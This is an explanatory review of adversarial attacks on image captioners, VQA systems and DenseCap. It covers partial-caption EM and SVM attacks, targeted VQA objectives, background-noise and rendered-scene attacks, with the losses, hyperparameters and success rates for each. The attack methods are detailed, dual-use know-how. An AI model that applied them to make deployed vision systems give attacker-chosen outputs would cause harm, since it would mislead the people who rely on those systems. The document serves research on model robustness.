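Yan Xu and colleagues attacked captioners with partial captions, which fix the words at some positions and leave the others free. One target was "A baseball player is ___ a bat on ___ field". Given an altered photograph of an airplane, the captioner produced "A baseball player is swinging a bat on a field". This kind of attack is stricter than a keyword attack, because a fixed word in the wrong place counts as a failure.

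To get the probability of a partial caption, they add up the probabilities of all the sentences that fit it:

$$P(S_{\text{fixed}} \mid I+\delta) = \sum_{S_{\text{free}}} P(S_{\text{fixed}}, S_{\text{free}} \mid I+\delta)$$

This sum is called the marginal likelihood. The attack maximizes its logarithm minus *λ* times the squared norm of the change *δ*. A larger *λ* penalizes the change more and so weakens the attack, while Chen and colleagues' *c* has the opposite effect. With three free words and a vocabulary of 10,000, the sum has 10<sup>12</sup> terms, too many to compute.

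Their first algorithm is generalized expectation maximization (EM). It introduces a set of weights *q* over the possible free words and uses a lower bound on the logarithm of the sum:

$$\log P(S_{\text{fixed}} \mid I+\delta) \;\geq\; \sum_{S_{\text{free}}} q(S_{\text{free}}) \log \frac{P(S_{\text{fixed}}, S_{\text{free}} \mid I+\delta)}{q(S_{\text{free}})}$$

The bound is an average of log probabilities, which are easy to differentiate. It is exact if *q* equals the true distribution of the free words given the fixed ones. The algorithm alternates between updating *q* with the image fixed (the E step) and changing the image with *q* fixed (the M step). The E step updates *q* from left to right, one free position at a time, and the M step uses Adam to raise the bound. To make the sum manageable, Yan Xu and colleagues kept only the three most likely words at each free position, which cuts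 the number of combinations from 10<sup>12</sup> to 27.

Take the target "a ___ runs", with one free word. On the current image the captioner starts with "a" with probability 0.90, and then:

| Free word | Probability after "a" | Probability that "runs" follows | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.040 |
| cat | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| man | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.060 |
| all others | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

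The products add up to 0.117, so the partial caption has a marginal likelihood of 0.90 × 0.117, or about 0.105. The most likely word after "a dog" is "sits", with probability 0.50, so greedy decoding produces "a dog sits" and the attack has not yet succeeded.

The E step gives "dog", "cat" and "man" the weights 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20 and drops the rest. The M step then changes the image to make "runs" more probable after each of these words, weighting "dog" most heavily. Suppose the probabilities of "runs" rise to 0.60, 0.50 and 0.70 and everything else in the table stays the same. The marginal likelihood is now about 0.48, and greedy decoding produces "a dog runs".

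A high marginal likelihood doesn't guarantee success, because it sums over every sentence that fits the attacker's chosen words, while the decoder writes only one sentence. If the image instead raised "runs" to 0.95 after "cat" and "man" but left it at 0.10 after "dog", the marginal likelihood would be about 0.47, nearly as high, and greedy decoding would still write "a dog sits".

The weights in the example come only from the words before the free position, as in the update that Yan Xu and colleagues published. An exact E step would also use the fixed words after that position. It would give "man" the largest weight, 0.51, because "runs" follows "a man" more often, and the attack would then push the caption towards "a man runs".

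### Comparing the target with one rival sentence

The second algorithm is a latent structural support vector machine (SVM). An SVM is trained to score the right output above the wrong ones by a margin. "Structural" means that each output is a whole sentence, and "latent" refers to the free words. The algorithm first fills the target's free positions from left to right with the captioner's most likely words. Then it searches for a high-scoring rival sentence, adding a bonus *ζ* to a word's log probability whenever the word differs from the target at a fixed position. Finally, it changes the image to make the completed target more probable and the rival less probable.

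In the example the completed target is "a dog runs". With *ζ* = 1 the bonus multiplies the probability of a wrong word by about 2.72. At the third position "sits" therefore scores 1.36 and "runs" scores 0.10, which makes "a dog sits" the rival. The probabilities of the two shared words, "a dog", cancel in the difference, so the update only raises "runs" and lowers "sits" after them. If "runs" reaches 0.60 and "sits" drops to 0.20, "sits" scores only 0.54 with the bonus. The rival is then the same sentence as the target, and the algorithm stops raising "runs" and lowering "sits".

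The SVM is faster than EM because it follows one completion instead of up to 27. With complete captions on Show-Attend-and-Tell, the SVM took 28 seconds per image and EM took 95.

### Results on three captioners

Yan Xu and colleagues attacked Show-and-Tell, Show-Attend-and-Tell and SCST, a captioner trained by reinforcement learning that also receives image features at every word. They took 1,000 MSCOCO photographs and gave each one five target sentences, for 5,000 targets per captioner. The targets were captions that the same captioner had generated for other photographs. From each target they also made six partial captions, three with one to three free words and three with one to three fixed words. They chose the positions at random, excluding the first word, which was usually "a". All attacks in the table used *λ* = 0.1.

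| Target | Show-Attend-and-Tell: EM | SVM | SCST: EM | SVM | Show-and-Tell: EM | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete caption | 99.3% | 98.1% | 99.2% | 98.0% | 44.0% | 49.2% |
| 1 free word | 91.5% | 91.3% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 50.3% | 58.1% |
| 2 free words | 75.9% | 84.7% | 74.4% | 85.8% | 40.9% | 46.3% |
| 3 free words | 56.0% | 75.3% | 51.8% | 76.0% | 34.1% | 39.8% |
| 1 fixed word | 89.1% | 85.0% | 63.4% | 56.9% | 46.1% | 28.7% |
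| 2 fixed words | 86.2% | 73.1% | 63.7% | 70.7% | 42.5% | 21.2% |
| 3 fixed words | 89.2% | 70.8% | 78.4% | 82.9% | 49.6% | 22.7% |

On Show-Attend-and-Tell and SCST, success falls steeply as the first few words become free. Yan Xu and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty in the free words, which affects the fixed words after them. In one failure from their supplement, the target was "A ___ of people playing ___ game of soccer". "Playing soccer" is a common phrase in the training captions, and the captioner wrote "A small of people playing soccer in a field". Once "soccer" followed "playing", no natural sentence could continue with "game of soccer".

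A partial caption is never harder to satisfy than the complete caption it came from, because an image that forces all the words also forces any selection of them. The drop from 99.3% to 56.0% therefore reflects a weakness of the algorithm and is not evidence of the captioner's resistance. An attacker with three free words could fill them in with plausible ones and run the complete-caption attack instead. On Show-Attend-and-Tell with EM, this would even take a smaller change to the image, with an average norm of 4.28 compared with 4.86 for three free words.

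Partial captions have a clearer advantage when the attacker cares about only one or two words. With EM, fixing a single word on Show-Attend-and-Tell took a perturbation with an average norm of 3.03. The rest of the caption often still describes the original scene. For instance, when only "is" and "holding" were fixed, the caption for the airplane photograph was ["A small airplane is holding a red and yellow kite"].

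With two or three free words, the SVM did better than EM on all three captioners, though it made larger changes on Show-Attend-and-Tell. Yan Xu and colleagues don't say which method is better overall, because the results depend on *λ* and, for the SVM, also on *ζ*. For complete captions on Show-Attend-and-Tell, raising *λ* lowered EM's success rate from 99.3% at *λ* = 0.1 to 94.0% at 1, 41.3% at 10 and 1.2% at 100, while the average norm fell from 4.28 to 0.27.

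### Why was Show-and-Tell harder to control?

Yan Xu and colleagues attribute the low rates on Show-and-Tell to the model receiving the image only once. Show-Attend-and-Tell and SCST feed image features to the decoder at every word, so the gradient for each fixed word has a direct path back to the pixels. In Show-and-Tell, the gradient for the sixth word must pass back through the decoder's memory at every earlier step, and each step multiplies it by another factor. If every factor were 0.7, only 17% of the gradient would remain after five steps. LSTMs are designed to limit this loss, but they don't eliminate it.

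A test with a different CNN supports part of this account. The main tests used Inception-v3 in Show-and-Tell and ResNet-101 in the other two captioners. When Yan Xu and colleagues switched Show-and-Tell to ResNet-101, EM's success rate on complete captions fell from 44.0% to 34.3%, so the choice of CNN cannot explain why EM reached 99.3% against Show-Attend-and-Tell. The two captioners still differ in other ways, including attention.

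They also counted successes by position on Show-and-Tell. With both algorithms, success declined towards the end of the caption, for complete captions as well as single fixed words. For complete captions, this would happen with any decoder that sometimes fails, because one wrong word changes the input for all the words after it. The result for single fixed words is better evidence that position itself matters, as there is no earlier fixed word to get wrong. But a later position also has more free words before it, and free words lowered success on the other two captioners too. A count by position for Show-Attend-and-Tell would help separate the two causes, but the paper gives one only for Show-and-Tell.

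### Reconciling 44.0% with 95.8%

Chen and colleagues had forced complete captions on Show-and-Tell 95.8% of the time, compared with 44.0% for EM. The two papers used separately trained copies of the captioner. To set the penalty on the size of the change, Chen and colleagues searched for a suitable *c* for each image, while Yan Xu and colleagues used one fixed weight for every image.

Yan Xu and colleagues also ran both methods on the trained TensorFlow copy that Chen and colleagues had attacked, using their own 1,000 photographs and 5,000 targets. They set the weight to 1 throughout.

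| Method | Success | Average norm, pixel values from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Show-and-Fool, maximizing logits | 52.3% | 1.52 |
| Show-and-Fool, margin loss | 65.9% | 1.74 |
| EM | 71.3% | 2.35 |
| SVM | 50.0% | 4.79 |

Much of the gap between 65.9% and 95.8% probably comes from fixing the weight *c* at 1 instead of searching for it. Chen and colleagues searched in five rounds, starting at *c* = 1 and retrying any image that failed there at *c* = 10.

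The re-run also changed the margin loss. Chen and colleagues report requiring each target word to lead by 1, but Yan Xu and colleagues used 10,000, the default in the published code. No word can lead by that much, so the loss keeps falling as any target word's lead grows, and a lead of 12 at the first word can offset a deficit of 0.5 at the fifth. Xu and colleagues' own SVM also did worse with a large constant. On Show-Attend-and-Tell with *λ* = 1, raising *ζ* from 0.5 to 10 lowered its success rate from 91.6% to 80.3% and increased the average norm from 2.26 to 3.22.

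Comparing these norms with Chen and colleagues' figures requires converting them to a scale from −1 to 1, on which the margin loss's average of 1.74 becomes 3.48. Chen and colleagues report 2.213, but they included only successful attacks, so the averages cover different sets of images.

EM's lead of about five points over the margin loss is not evidence for expectation maximization. When every word is fixed, EM has no free words to sum over, so its objective reduces to the log probability of the sentence minus the penalty. This is Chen and colleagues' log-probability loss with *c* = 1/*λ*. The re-run therefore compared two losses that Chen and colleagues had already proposed, and they had found almost no difference between the two when they searched over *c*.

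EM's result rose from 44.0% on Yan Xu and colleagues' copy of Show-and-Tell to 71.3% on the TensorFlow copy, even with a heavier penalty on the size of the change. They take this as a sign that separately trained copies differ in how easy they are to attack. The re-run also used different software and a different way of keeping pixel values in range, so the copies may not account for the whole increase. In any case, the 95.8% result shows that feeding in the image only once didn't protect Show-and-Tell from an attacker who tuned the penalty for each photograph.

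### Removing a word and keeping the rest

Making a captioner leave out a person is a different problem from making it mention a bird. In *CAPatch*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested this with adversarial patches, small patterns that an attacker can print and place in a scene. They optimized two patches against a ResNet-101 classifier, one for "bus" and one for "bird", and added each to 1,000 photographs. The captioner Show-Attend-and-Tell then mentioned a bus in 40.4% of its captions and a bird in 32.1%, but words such as "person" and "man" disappeared in only about 11%. One caption, "A man sitting on a bench with a bird on a bench", included the bird but still mentioned the man.

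An attacker who wants to remove a word also lacks a target sentence. To replace a word, an attacker can change it in the original caption and use an ordinary full-sentence loss, as Bhattad and colleagues did. But to remove a dog, the attacker would need to know how the captioner would describe the same scene without one. Any unrelated sentence would avoid the word "dog", so the attack needs a second condition that keeps the rest of the description accurate.

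Ji, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Attacking Image Captioning Towards Accuracy-Preserving Target Words Removal*, designed an attack called Show, Mask, and Tell to remove target words while keeping the caption accurate. They trained a generator to produce the noise for an image, using a loss with one part for removing the target words, one for keeping the caption accurate, and one for filtering the noise. On two captioners, the attack removed 93.8% and 91.9% of the target words and kept 97.3% and 97.4% of the accuracy. These figures are separate averages, so they don't give the share of images for which the attack achieved both aims.

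A later removal attack, *Hiding-in-Plain-Sight (HiPS) Attack on CLIP for Targetted Object Removal from Images* (2024), scores the conditions separately and then combines the scores. One score measures whether the target object is gone from the caption, and another measures whether the remaining objects are still there. A word search alone would count a dog as removed if the caption said "puppy" instead, so when the search gives no clear answer, the evaluation also compares word embeddings, vectors that are close together for words with related meanings. The evaluation still misjudges an occasional caption.

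An attacker can also remove words using physical objects if the rest of the caption doesn't have to stay accurate. Shibo Zhang and colleagues had volunteers wear printed patches that covered 5% of the camera image, and kept the chosen keywords out of the caption in 92.4% of cases. They optimized the patches to produce a complete target caption, which helps suppress the original words but isn't designed to preserve the rest of the description.

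## How is a question answering system made to give a chosen answer?

A VQA system picks one answer from a fixed list, so an attacker doesn't have to deal with word order, free positions or a decoder's search. The 2018 attack by Xiaojun Xu and colleagues takes one question and one target answer and needs white-box access to the system.

They wanted to maximise the probability of the target answer and to ignore the size of the change as long as it stayed below a limit. The C&W attack instead stops raising the target's logit once the lead reaches *κ*, and it always penalises larger changes.

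### The objective

For a photograph *I*, an altered version *I′*, a question *Q* and a target answer *t*, Xu and colleagues minimize

$$-\log J_t(I',Q) \;+\; \lambda_1\, \mathbf{1}[r \neq t]\,\bigl(\log K + \log J_r(I',Q)\bigr) \;+\; \lambda_2 \max\{0,\; d(I',I) - B + s\}$$

Here *J<sub>t</sub>* is the probability of the target, *r* is the answer with the highest current probability, and *K* is the number of answers on the list. The distance *d* is the RMS change, with a limit *B* of 20 grey levels and a slack *s* (*ε* in the paper) of 2. The weights are *λ*<sub>1</sub> = 1 and *λ*<sub>2</sub> = 10.

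The target term, −log *J<sub>t</sub>*, is the ordinary training loss with the attacker's answer in place of the true one. Minimizing it raises the probability of the attacker's answer.

The rival term, weighted by *λ*<sub>1</sub>, lowers the probability of whichever answer currently ranks highest. This answer can change between steps, so if "baseball" drops below "soccer", the term starts to lower "soccer" instead. The term disappears once the target ranks highest. The constant log *K* keeps it from going below zero, because the most probable of *K* answers has a probability of at least 1/*K*.

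Suppose that the question is "What sport is this?", the system answers "baseball", and the attacker wants "tennis". With 3,000 answers, log *K* is 8.01, and the two terms develop like this:

| Stage | Probability of "tennis" | Probability of "baseball" | Target term | Rival term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.02 | 0.90 | 3.91 | 7.90 | 11.81 |
| Just before the answer changes | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 7.31 | 8.11 |
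| Just after | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Later | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |

Until the answer changes, the softmax normalizer cancels out of the sum, leaving log *K* plus the rival's logit minus the target's logit. This is the C&W margin up to a constant. The two methods differ only once "tennis" becomes the top answer, because the target term keeps raising its probability after that.

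The distance term is zero when the RMS change is 18 grey levels or less, and it grows by 10 for each grey level above that. Two images with changes of 5 and 17 are therefore equally good if their answer probabilities are the same.

### Running the attack

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Add random noise to the photograph, with the change to each pixel value drawn uniformly from −20 to 20.
2. Run the system on the image and the question, and note its answer.
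3. If the answer is the target and at least 50 steps have passed, stop and return the image.
4. Otherwise, update the image with Adam at a learning rate of 1.0 and go back to step 2. Give up after 1,000 updates.

Xu and colleagues also tried plain gradient descent and another optimizer, RMSProp, but Adam always had the best success rate. They ran the algorithm from several random starts and kept the best result.

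The minimum of 50 steps raises the final probability of easy targets. If the target becomes the most probable answer at step 20, the attack has about 30 more steps to raise its probability further. If this happens at step 400, the run ends at once, perhaps with the target only slightly ahead of the next answer. A low final probability can therefore mean that the run stopped as soon as the target became the most probable answer, not that the system resisted the attack.

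Xu and colleagues report an average distance below 10 for their altered images, which is hard to reconcile with the random start. Uniform noise between −20 and 20 has an RMS size of about 11.5 grey levels, and the objective does nothing to shrink a change of that size. Either their program started from weaker noise, or the average includes the smaller changes of the C&W attack, which they ran for comparison.

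Because the objective contains one question, each new question about the same photograph needs a separate run. *Mimic and Fool* (Chaturvedi and Garain, 2019) avoids this by matching the CNN features of a second photograph, so it needs only one run per image, regardless of the questions.

### Does the best solution stay within the limit?

Xu and colleagues proved that, under one condition, an image that minimizes the objective never exceeds the limit *B*. The proof is in the *Supplemental material to "Fooling Vision and Language Models"*, and the condition is

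$$\lambda_2 s \;>\; -\log J_t(I,Q) + \lambda_1 \log K$$

where *J<sub>t</sub>*(*I*, *Q*) is the target's probability on the unaltered photograph.

An image beyond the limit has a distance term above *λ*<sub>2</sub>*s*, and its other two terms cannot be negative, so its total is also above *λ*<sub>2</sub>*s*. The unaltered photograph's distance term is zero, so its total is at most the right-hand side of the condition. If the condition holds, the unaltered photograph has a lower total than every image beyond the limit, so none of those images can be the minimum.

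With the published settings, the left-hand side is 10 × 2 = 20. The right-hand side depends on the target's initial probability. If that probability was 1 in 10,000, the right-hand side is 9.21 + 8.01 = 17.22, and the condition holds. If it was 1 in a million, the right-hand side is 13.82 + 8.01 = 21.83, and the condition fails. The condition holds when the initial probability is above 3,000 × *e*<sup>−20</sup>, or about 6 in a million.

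That is a low threshold for a plausible wrong answer, since an even split among 3,000 answers would give each one a probability of 333 in a million. An answer that doesn't fit the question may well start below the threshold. The attack may still find an image within the limit for such a target, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. A heavier penalty would easily solve this, because doubling *λ*<sub>2</sub> to 20 lowers the threshold to about 1 in 10<sup>14</sup>.

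A bigger restriction is that the theorem applies only to the true minimum, which Adam may not find because the objective passes through a deep network and can have many local minima. The algorithm also stops at the first success after 50 steps, whether or not it has reached the minimum, and its stopping test checks the answer but not the distance. The theorem doesn't guarantee success either, since an image can stay within the limit and still not produce the attacker's chosen answer.

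The experiments are better evidence that the images stayed within the limit. Xu and colleagues report that the distance term reaches zero with these settings, which means the RMS change is at most 18.

### The two systems and three sets of targets

MCB is named after multimodal compact bilinear pooling, which combines image and question features by approximating the product of every pair. N2NMN is the modular network, which chooses its layout to suit each question. Both systems get their image features from ResNet-152, a CNN, and they scored similarly on the VQA benchmark. MCB had additional training data from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with detailed annotations.

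Xu and colleagues built three sets of targets, each made up of triples of a photograph, a question and an answer:

| Set | Photographs | Question-answer pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 100 | One chosen by hand for each photograph | 100 |
| VQA-A | 5 | 6,000 | 30,000 |
| VQA-B | 5,000 | 10 | 50,000 |

For Gold, the researchers chose questions that made sense for the photograph and that both systems answered correctly. For each one, they wrote a target answer that suited the question but was wrong for the photograph. These are the most realistic cases, because an attacker would normally want a believable false answer about something in the photograph.

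VQA-A tests many targets on few photographs. The paper describes its 6,000 question-answer pairs as randomly selected, but according to the supplement, half came from the 1,000 most frequent questions, each with its three most frequent answers. The other half came from the 1,000 least frequent questions, each with its three least frequent answers. Xu and colleagues first dropped answers that occurred fewer than three times in the training data, many of which were typing errors such as "kitten" for "kitchen". The average success rate on VQA-A therefore depends on an equal mix of very common and very rare targets, whereas ordinary questions mostly lie between the two.

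VQA-B reverses the design and tests ten question-answer pairs on 5,000 photographs. Five pairs are popular, such as "What room is this?" with the answer "bathroom", and five are rare, such as "What is the fence covered with?" with the answer "net".

### How often the attack succeeded

On Gold, both the new attack and the C&W attack succeeded every time against both systems. On VQA-A, the success rates were:

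| System | Attack | Range over the five photographs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCB | New attack | 94.67–95.15% | 94.9% |
| MCB | C&W | 94.10–94.78% | 94.4% |
| N2NMN | New attack | 94.25–96.15% | 95.3% |
| N2NMN | C&W | 93.78–95.37% | 94.6% |

The new attack forced between 22 and 47 more of the 6,000 targets on each photograph, an improvement of less than one percentage point.

The rates hardly differ between photographs, and this pattern is even clearer in VQA-B. For each system, nine of the ten question-answer pairs succeeded on all 5,000 photographs, and the tenth failed on all of them. Success depended on the question and answer and hardly at all on the picture, so the 50,000 triples are closer to ten observations than to 50,000 as a test of which answers an attacker can force.

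Two features of the scoring affect these rates in opposite directions. The first is that only the exact target counted as a success. For "Where is the boy's shadow?", the target was "to left", and both systems answered "left" on all five photographs, which counted as ten failures. According to the supplement, the reported rates are therefore an underestimate.

But the systems may have already given some of the target answers for the unaltered photographs. One of the popular pairs in VQA-B is "Is it raining?" with the answer "no", which a system would presumably give for most photographs. The description of VQA-A and VQA-B doesn't mention removing such targets. Chaturvedi and Garain did remove comparable cases from their own test of N2NMN. In 1,707 of 5,208 image-question pairs, N2NMN gave the same answer for the photograph as for a completely black image. The Gold set doesn't have this problem,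 because both systems answered correctly before the attack and every target was a wrong answer.

### Why the new attack produced more confident answers

The new attack had a clearer advantage in the probability that the system gave to the target. On Gold, this probability was above 0.7 in almost all cases for both systems. The C&W attack produced much lower probabilities on the same targets.

Much of this difference comes from how Xu and colleagues set up the C&W attack. Their version did not require the target answer to score higher than every other answer, so its loss stopped changing once the target matched the highest-scoring alternative. From then on, only the distance penalty had a gradient, and it moved the image back towards the original. Such an attack tends to end with the two answers nearly tied, and a tied answer cannot have a probability above one half.

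A larger required lead *κ* would avoid this. If only one other answer has a significant probability, a lead of 3 logits gives the target a probability of about 0.95. The comparison shows that the new attack beats C&W when C&W's required lead is zero, but it doesn't show that the margin loss can't produce confident answers.

The small gain in success may also be due to how Xu and colleagues set up the C&W attack. They fixed its distance weight at 0.1 after a grid search instead of tuning it for each image, which could have made it miss a few targets. The same thing probably happened when Yan Xu and colleagues re-ran Show-and-Fool.

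The C&W loss formula in the supplement also has a mistake. It subtracts the target's loss from the current answer's loss, which can never give a positive number, and then replaces negative numbers with zero, so the result is always zero. An attack with that loss would only shrink the change to the image. Since the C&W runs succeeded about 94% of the time, the program must have subtracted in the opposite order.

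### Adding noise only to the background

Chaturvedi and Garain (2020), in *Attacking vqa systems via adversarial background noise*, added noise only to background pixels, leaving the objects in the picture unchanged. This amounts to multiplying the noise by a mask that is 1 on the background and 0 everywhere else. The attacker chooses the answer, as in the attack of Xu and colleagues.

If the restriction leaves every pixel of an object unchanged, the attack cannot cause a wrong answer about the object's shape by damaging the object's appearance. It can still change the features that describe the object, because each feature in the later layers of a CNN depends on a wide area of the image. For an object in front of a plain wall, that area includes much of the wall.

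Chaturvedi and Garain attacked N2NMN and the MAC network (Memory, Attention and Composition), which answers a question through a series of reasoning steps. They used the datasets SHAPES (simple coloured shapes), CLEVR (computer-rendered scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders) and VQA v2.0 (ordinary photographs).

"Attacking VQA Systems via Adversarial Background Noise" separately tested target answers of the same category as the original and target answers of a different category. Its supplementary material has an example in which N2NMN originally answered 1 to the question "How many people are in the photo?". One altered version of the photograph changed the answer to 6, also a number, and another changed it to "brown".

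On 1,000 image-question pairs from CLEVR, the attack always succeeded against both systems when the target answer was in the same category. When the target answer was in a different category, the attack succeeded 73.9% of the time against MAC and 22.3% of the time against N2NMN. Chaturvedi and Garain also report a high success rate for same-category answers on 500 pairs from VQA v2.0.

The 100% on CLEVR is not directly comparable with the 94 to 96% on VQA-A. CLEVR's answers are colours, shapes, sizes, materials, small numbers, "yes" and "no", so the system chooses from far fewer than 3,000 answers. A same-category target is also always a sensible answer to the question, so Gold is the closer comparison, and the attack of Xu and colleagues also reached 100% there. The background attack shows that an attacker can fully control which sensible answer the system gives without altering the objects'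 pixels, at least in simple rendered scenes.

The rate was lower on SHAPES, at 68.9% against N2NMN. SHAPES questions have yes-or-no answers, such as "is a circle right of a blue shape?", so the attacker has only one wrong answer to choose, and a targeted attack is the same as an untargeted one.

Some of the failed attacks with different-category targets came close. Asked the colour of a big matte object, with "cube" as the target, N2NMN answered "cylinder", which is the wrong shape but still a shape rather than a colour. Chaturvedi (2022) later wrote in his doctoral thesis, *On Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Systems*, that background noise easily fools VQA systems into answers of either category, but the 22.3% success rate for N2NMN on CLEVR is too low to support "easily".

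### Changing the lighting, material and geometry of a scene

*Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2017) alters the scene an image is rendered from instead of the image itself. It places a renderer, a program that turns a description of a 3D scene into a picture, in front of the VQA system. The attacker adjusts properties of the scene, the renderer draws a new picture, and the system answers the question about it.

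The attack is untargeted, so the attacker can't choose which wrong answer the system gives. The attack's loss is the probability of the correct answer, and lowering it far enough makes another answer the most probable. In one case, the system's answer to a question about an object's shape became "no".

They attacked IEP (Inferring and Executing Programs), which turns a question into a small program and runs the program on the image with network modules. They randomly picked 100 CLEVR images for which IEP had answered all the questions correctly.

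A differentiable renderer lets the attacker compute gradients from the answer back through the picture to the scene. The attacker can then use an iterative version of the fast gradient sign method to change three kinds of scene property: surface normals (the direction each point of a surface faces), illumination (the light arriving from each direction) and material (how surfaces reflect that light). Zeng and colleagues allowed each pixel value in the resulting picture to change by at most 18 grey levels, so that all the attacks worked under the same limit.

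| What the attacker changes | Success | RMS change in the picture, in grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels directly | 96.33% | 0.3 |
| Surface normals | 83.67% | 1.0 |
| Illumination | 48.67% | 1.4 |
| Material | 8.33% | 1.8 |
| All three scene properties | 90.67% | 1.3 |

Zeng and colleagues give the change per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, with the three colour values combined, so the sizes in the last column are their figures divided by √3 and multiplied by 255. All the success rates are multiples of 1/300, which suggests that the test used three questions for each of the 100 images.

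Attacks succeed less often when the property they change affects more of the picture at once. An attack on pixels can set every value separately, but changing the light or the material changes many pixels together, so the attacker has far less freedom to construct the exact pattern that misleads the network. Surface normals are almost as flexible as pixels because the attacker can set them separately at every point. That also makes them the least realistic of the three properties, since copying the attack in the real world would mean reshaping an object's surface point by point. The 83.67% is therefore weak evidence of how well an attack with a lamp or a coat of paint would work.

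Changing the material worked no better on questions about material than on other questions. The limit on visible change was too strict for rubber to look much like metal.

For a more realistic test, Zeng and colleagues used the 3D program Blender, which can also move and rotate objects but provides no gradients. They estimated the gradient for each scene property by raising it slightly, lowering it slightly, rendering both scenes and comparing the results:

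$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial X_d} \approx \frac{\mathcal{L}(X + h\,e_d) - \mathcal{L}(X - h\,e_d)}{2h}$$

Here *X* is the list of scene properties, *X<sub>d</sub>* is the property being tested, *e<sub>d</sub>* is a vector that is 1 for that property and 0 for the others, and *h* is a small step. The attacker needs only the answer probabilities to compute this, so the method also works without access to the system's weights.

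Within 500 steps, the scene attack found a wrong answer for 22 of 100 targets, compared with 66 for a pixel attack that estimated its gradients in the same way. The pixel attack reached 93 within 1,200 steps. Zeng and colleagues stopped the scene attack at 500 steps because of the computation it required, so it might also have found more wrong answers if it had run longer.

Many of the successful attacks worked mainly by changing the colour of the object the question was about. Unlike background noise, this kind of change can make the original answer wrong. If a red cube becomes noticeably less red, a system that stops answering "red" may not have made a mistake. Zeng and colleagues inspected the images and concluded that their penalty on visible changes had kept the original answers correct, but they don't report having other people answer the questions about the altered scenes.

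## Did attention, region detection or modular design protect the systems?

The systems that Xiaojun Xu and colleagues attacked in 2018 do more than classify a whole image. DenseCap, a dense captioning model, finds regions before describing them. MCB and N2NMN use attention to select parts of the image, and N2NMN also assembles a different network for each question. In 2017 there was some reason to hope that such designs would resist attacks, because altered stop signs that fooled image classifiers had failed to fool object detectors, which draw a box around each object and label it.

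In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues reported in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that the physical adversarial examples of the time did not disrupt detection from a moving platform. They thought the altered pattern worked only from a small range of distances. In October, in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, they tested signs that another group had covered with posters and stickers to fool a sign classifier. Two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, detected these signs about as well as real ones.

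The other group had cropped each sign out of the photograph before classifying it, so the pattern probably reached the classifier at nearly the same size and position every time. A detector has to place its own boxes, and their placement is never quite accurate. Lu and colleagues argued that a pattern would therefore have to work however the box shifted. They claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical pattern that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

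Two months later, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017), by three of the four authors, showed that a tiny change to a single digital image could make Faster R-CNN miss a stop sign or label it a vase. The changes had to be large only if they were meant to work from many viewpoints, and even larger for printed signs. In 2018, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* and *ShapeShifter* also presented physical signs that fooled detectors.

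The attacks on captioning and VQA systems alter a single digital image, so changes in distance and angle don't hinder them. Imprecise bounding boxes, such as DenseCap's, might still have hindered the attacks.

### Region detection

*DenseCap* (Johnson, Karpathy and Li, 2015) locates and describes many regions of an image in one pass. A CNN computes features for the whole image. A localization layer then scores boxes of several shapes around each point of the feature grid, for a total of 17,280 boxes in a 720 × 540 pixel image. An RNN generates a short phrase, such as "red light", for each of the highest-scoring boxes.

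DenseCap's training loss has five terms. Four of them cover the confidence and position of each box, which the system predicts twice, first in the localization layer and again in a later network that refines the predictions. The fifth is the usual log-probability loss for the captions.

Xu and colleagues reused this loss. They kept the photograph's true regions *R<sub>i</sub>*, paired every one of them with the same target caption *C*, and minimized

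$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DenseCap}}\bigl(I', \{(R_i, C)\}\bigr) + \lambda\, d(I', I)$$

over the altered image *I′*, where *d* is again the size of the change. Suppose that the true regions contain a plate, a cup and a table, and the target is "a window on a building". Four terms of the loss reward DenseCap for finding the plate, the cup and the table. The fifth rewards it for describing each of them as a window on a building. The attack therefore doesn't have to defeat the region detector, which can go on working normally.

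DenseCap's design makes this easy. Earlier detectors rounded box positions to whole grid cells, which blocks gradients. Johnson and colleagues replaced the rounding with interpolation to train the whole system at once, and an attacker with white-box access gets the same gradients. Imprecise boxes are also less of an obstacle here than on the road, because the attacker can compute the gradient through the boxes DenseCap places on the photograph.

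Xu and colleagues made three sets from Visual Genome for their experiments. Caption A combines 5 target captions with 1,000 photographs, and Caption B combines 1,000 captions with 5 photographs. Gold has 100 photographs that DenseCap described correctly, each paired with a hand-picked, unrelated caption.

An attack on DenseCap counted as a failure only if none of the model's five highest-ranked captions had a METEOR score above 0.15 against the target. On Caption A, 17 of the 5,000 pairs failed (0.34%), all with the target "white clouds in blue sky". On Gold, one photograph failed. The reported success rate on Caption B was 97.24%, but the 148 failures given in the appendix would make it 97.04%.

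Exact-match rates were much lower. For each of the five target captions in Caption A, on average more than 30% of DenseCap's top captions matched the target word for word. For three of the five, the single top caption matched exactly on more than half of the photographs.

One of the published examples helps to explain the gap. Its target was "a window on a building", and these were DenseCap's top five captions for the altered photograph, with METEOR scores worked out from the metric's original formula (later versions weight words differently):

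| Caption | Exact match | METEOR |
|---|---|---|
| a window on a building | Yes | 1.00 |
| a window in the building | No | 0.51 |
| a blue and white curtain | No | 0.10 |
| a large white building | No | 0.20 |
| red and white flag on a building | No | 0.57 |

The exact-match measure is the share of the top captions that match the target exactly. One of this photograph's five captions does, so it scores 20% when all five are counted. The loose measure is met if at least one of the five is acceptable, and here four are. One of those four is about a flag, and it is acceptable because it shares the words "on a building" with the target.

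The threshold of 0.15 is also low, since DenseCap's captions for unaltered photographs have an average METEOR score of 0.27 against human descriptions, or 0.31 if the system receives the correct boxes. On the other hand, exact match is too strict for short phrases. "Window on a building" counts as a failure because it lacks an article before "window". Xu and colleagues add that DenseCap involves some randomness, so the same image may produce different captions on different runs.

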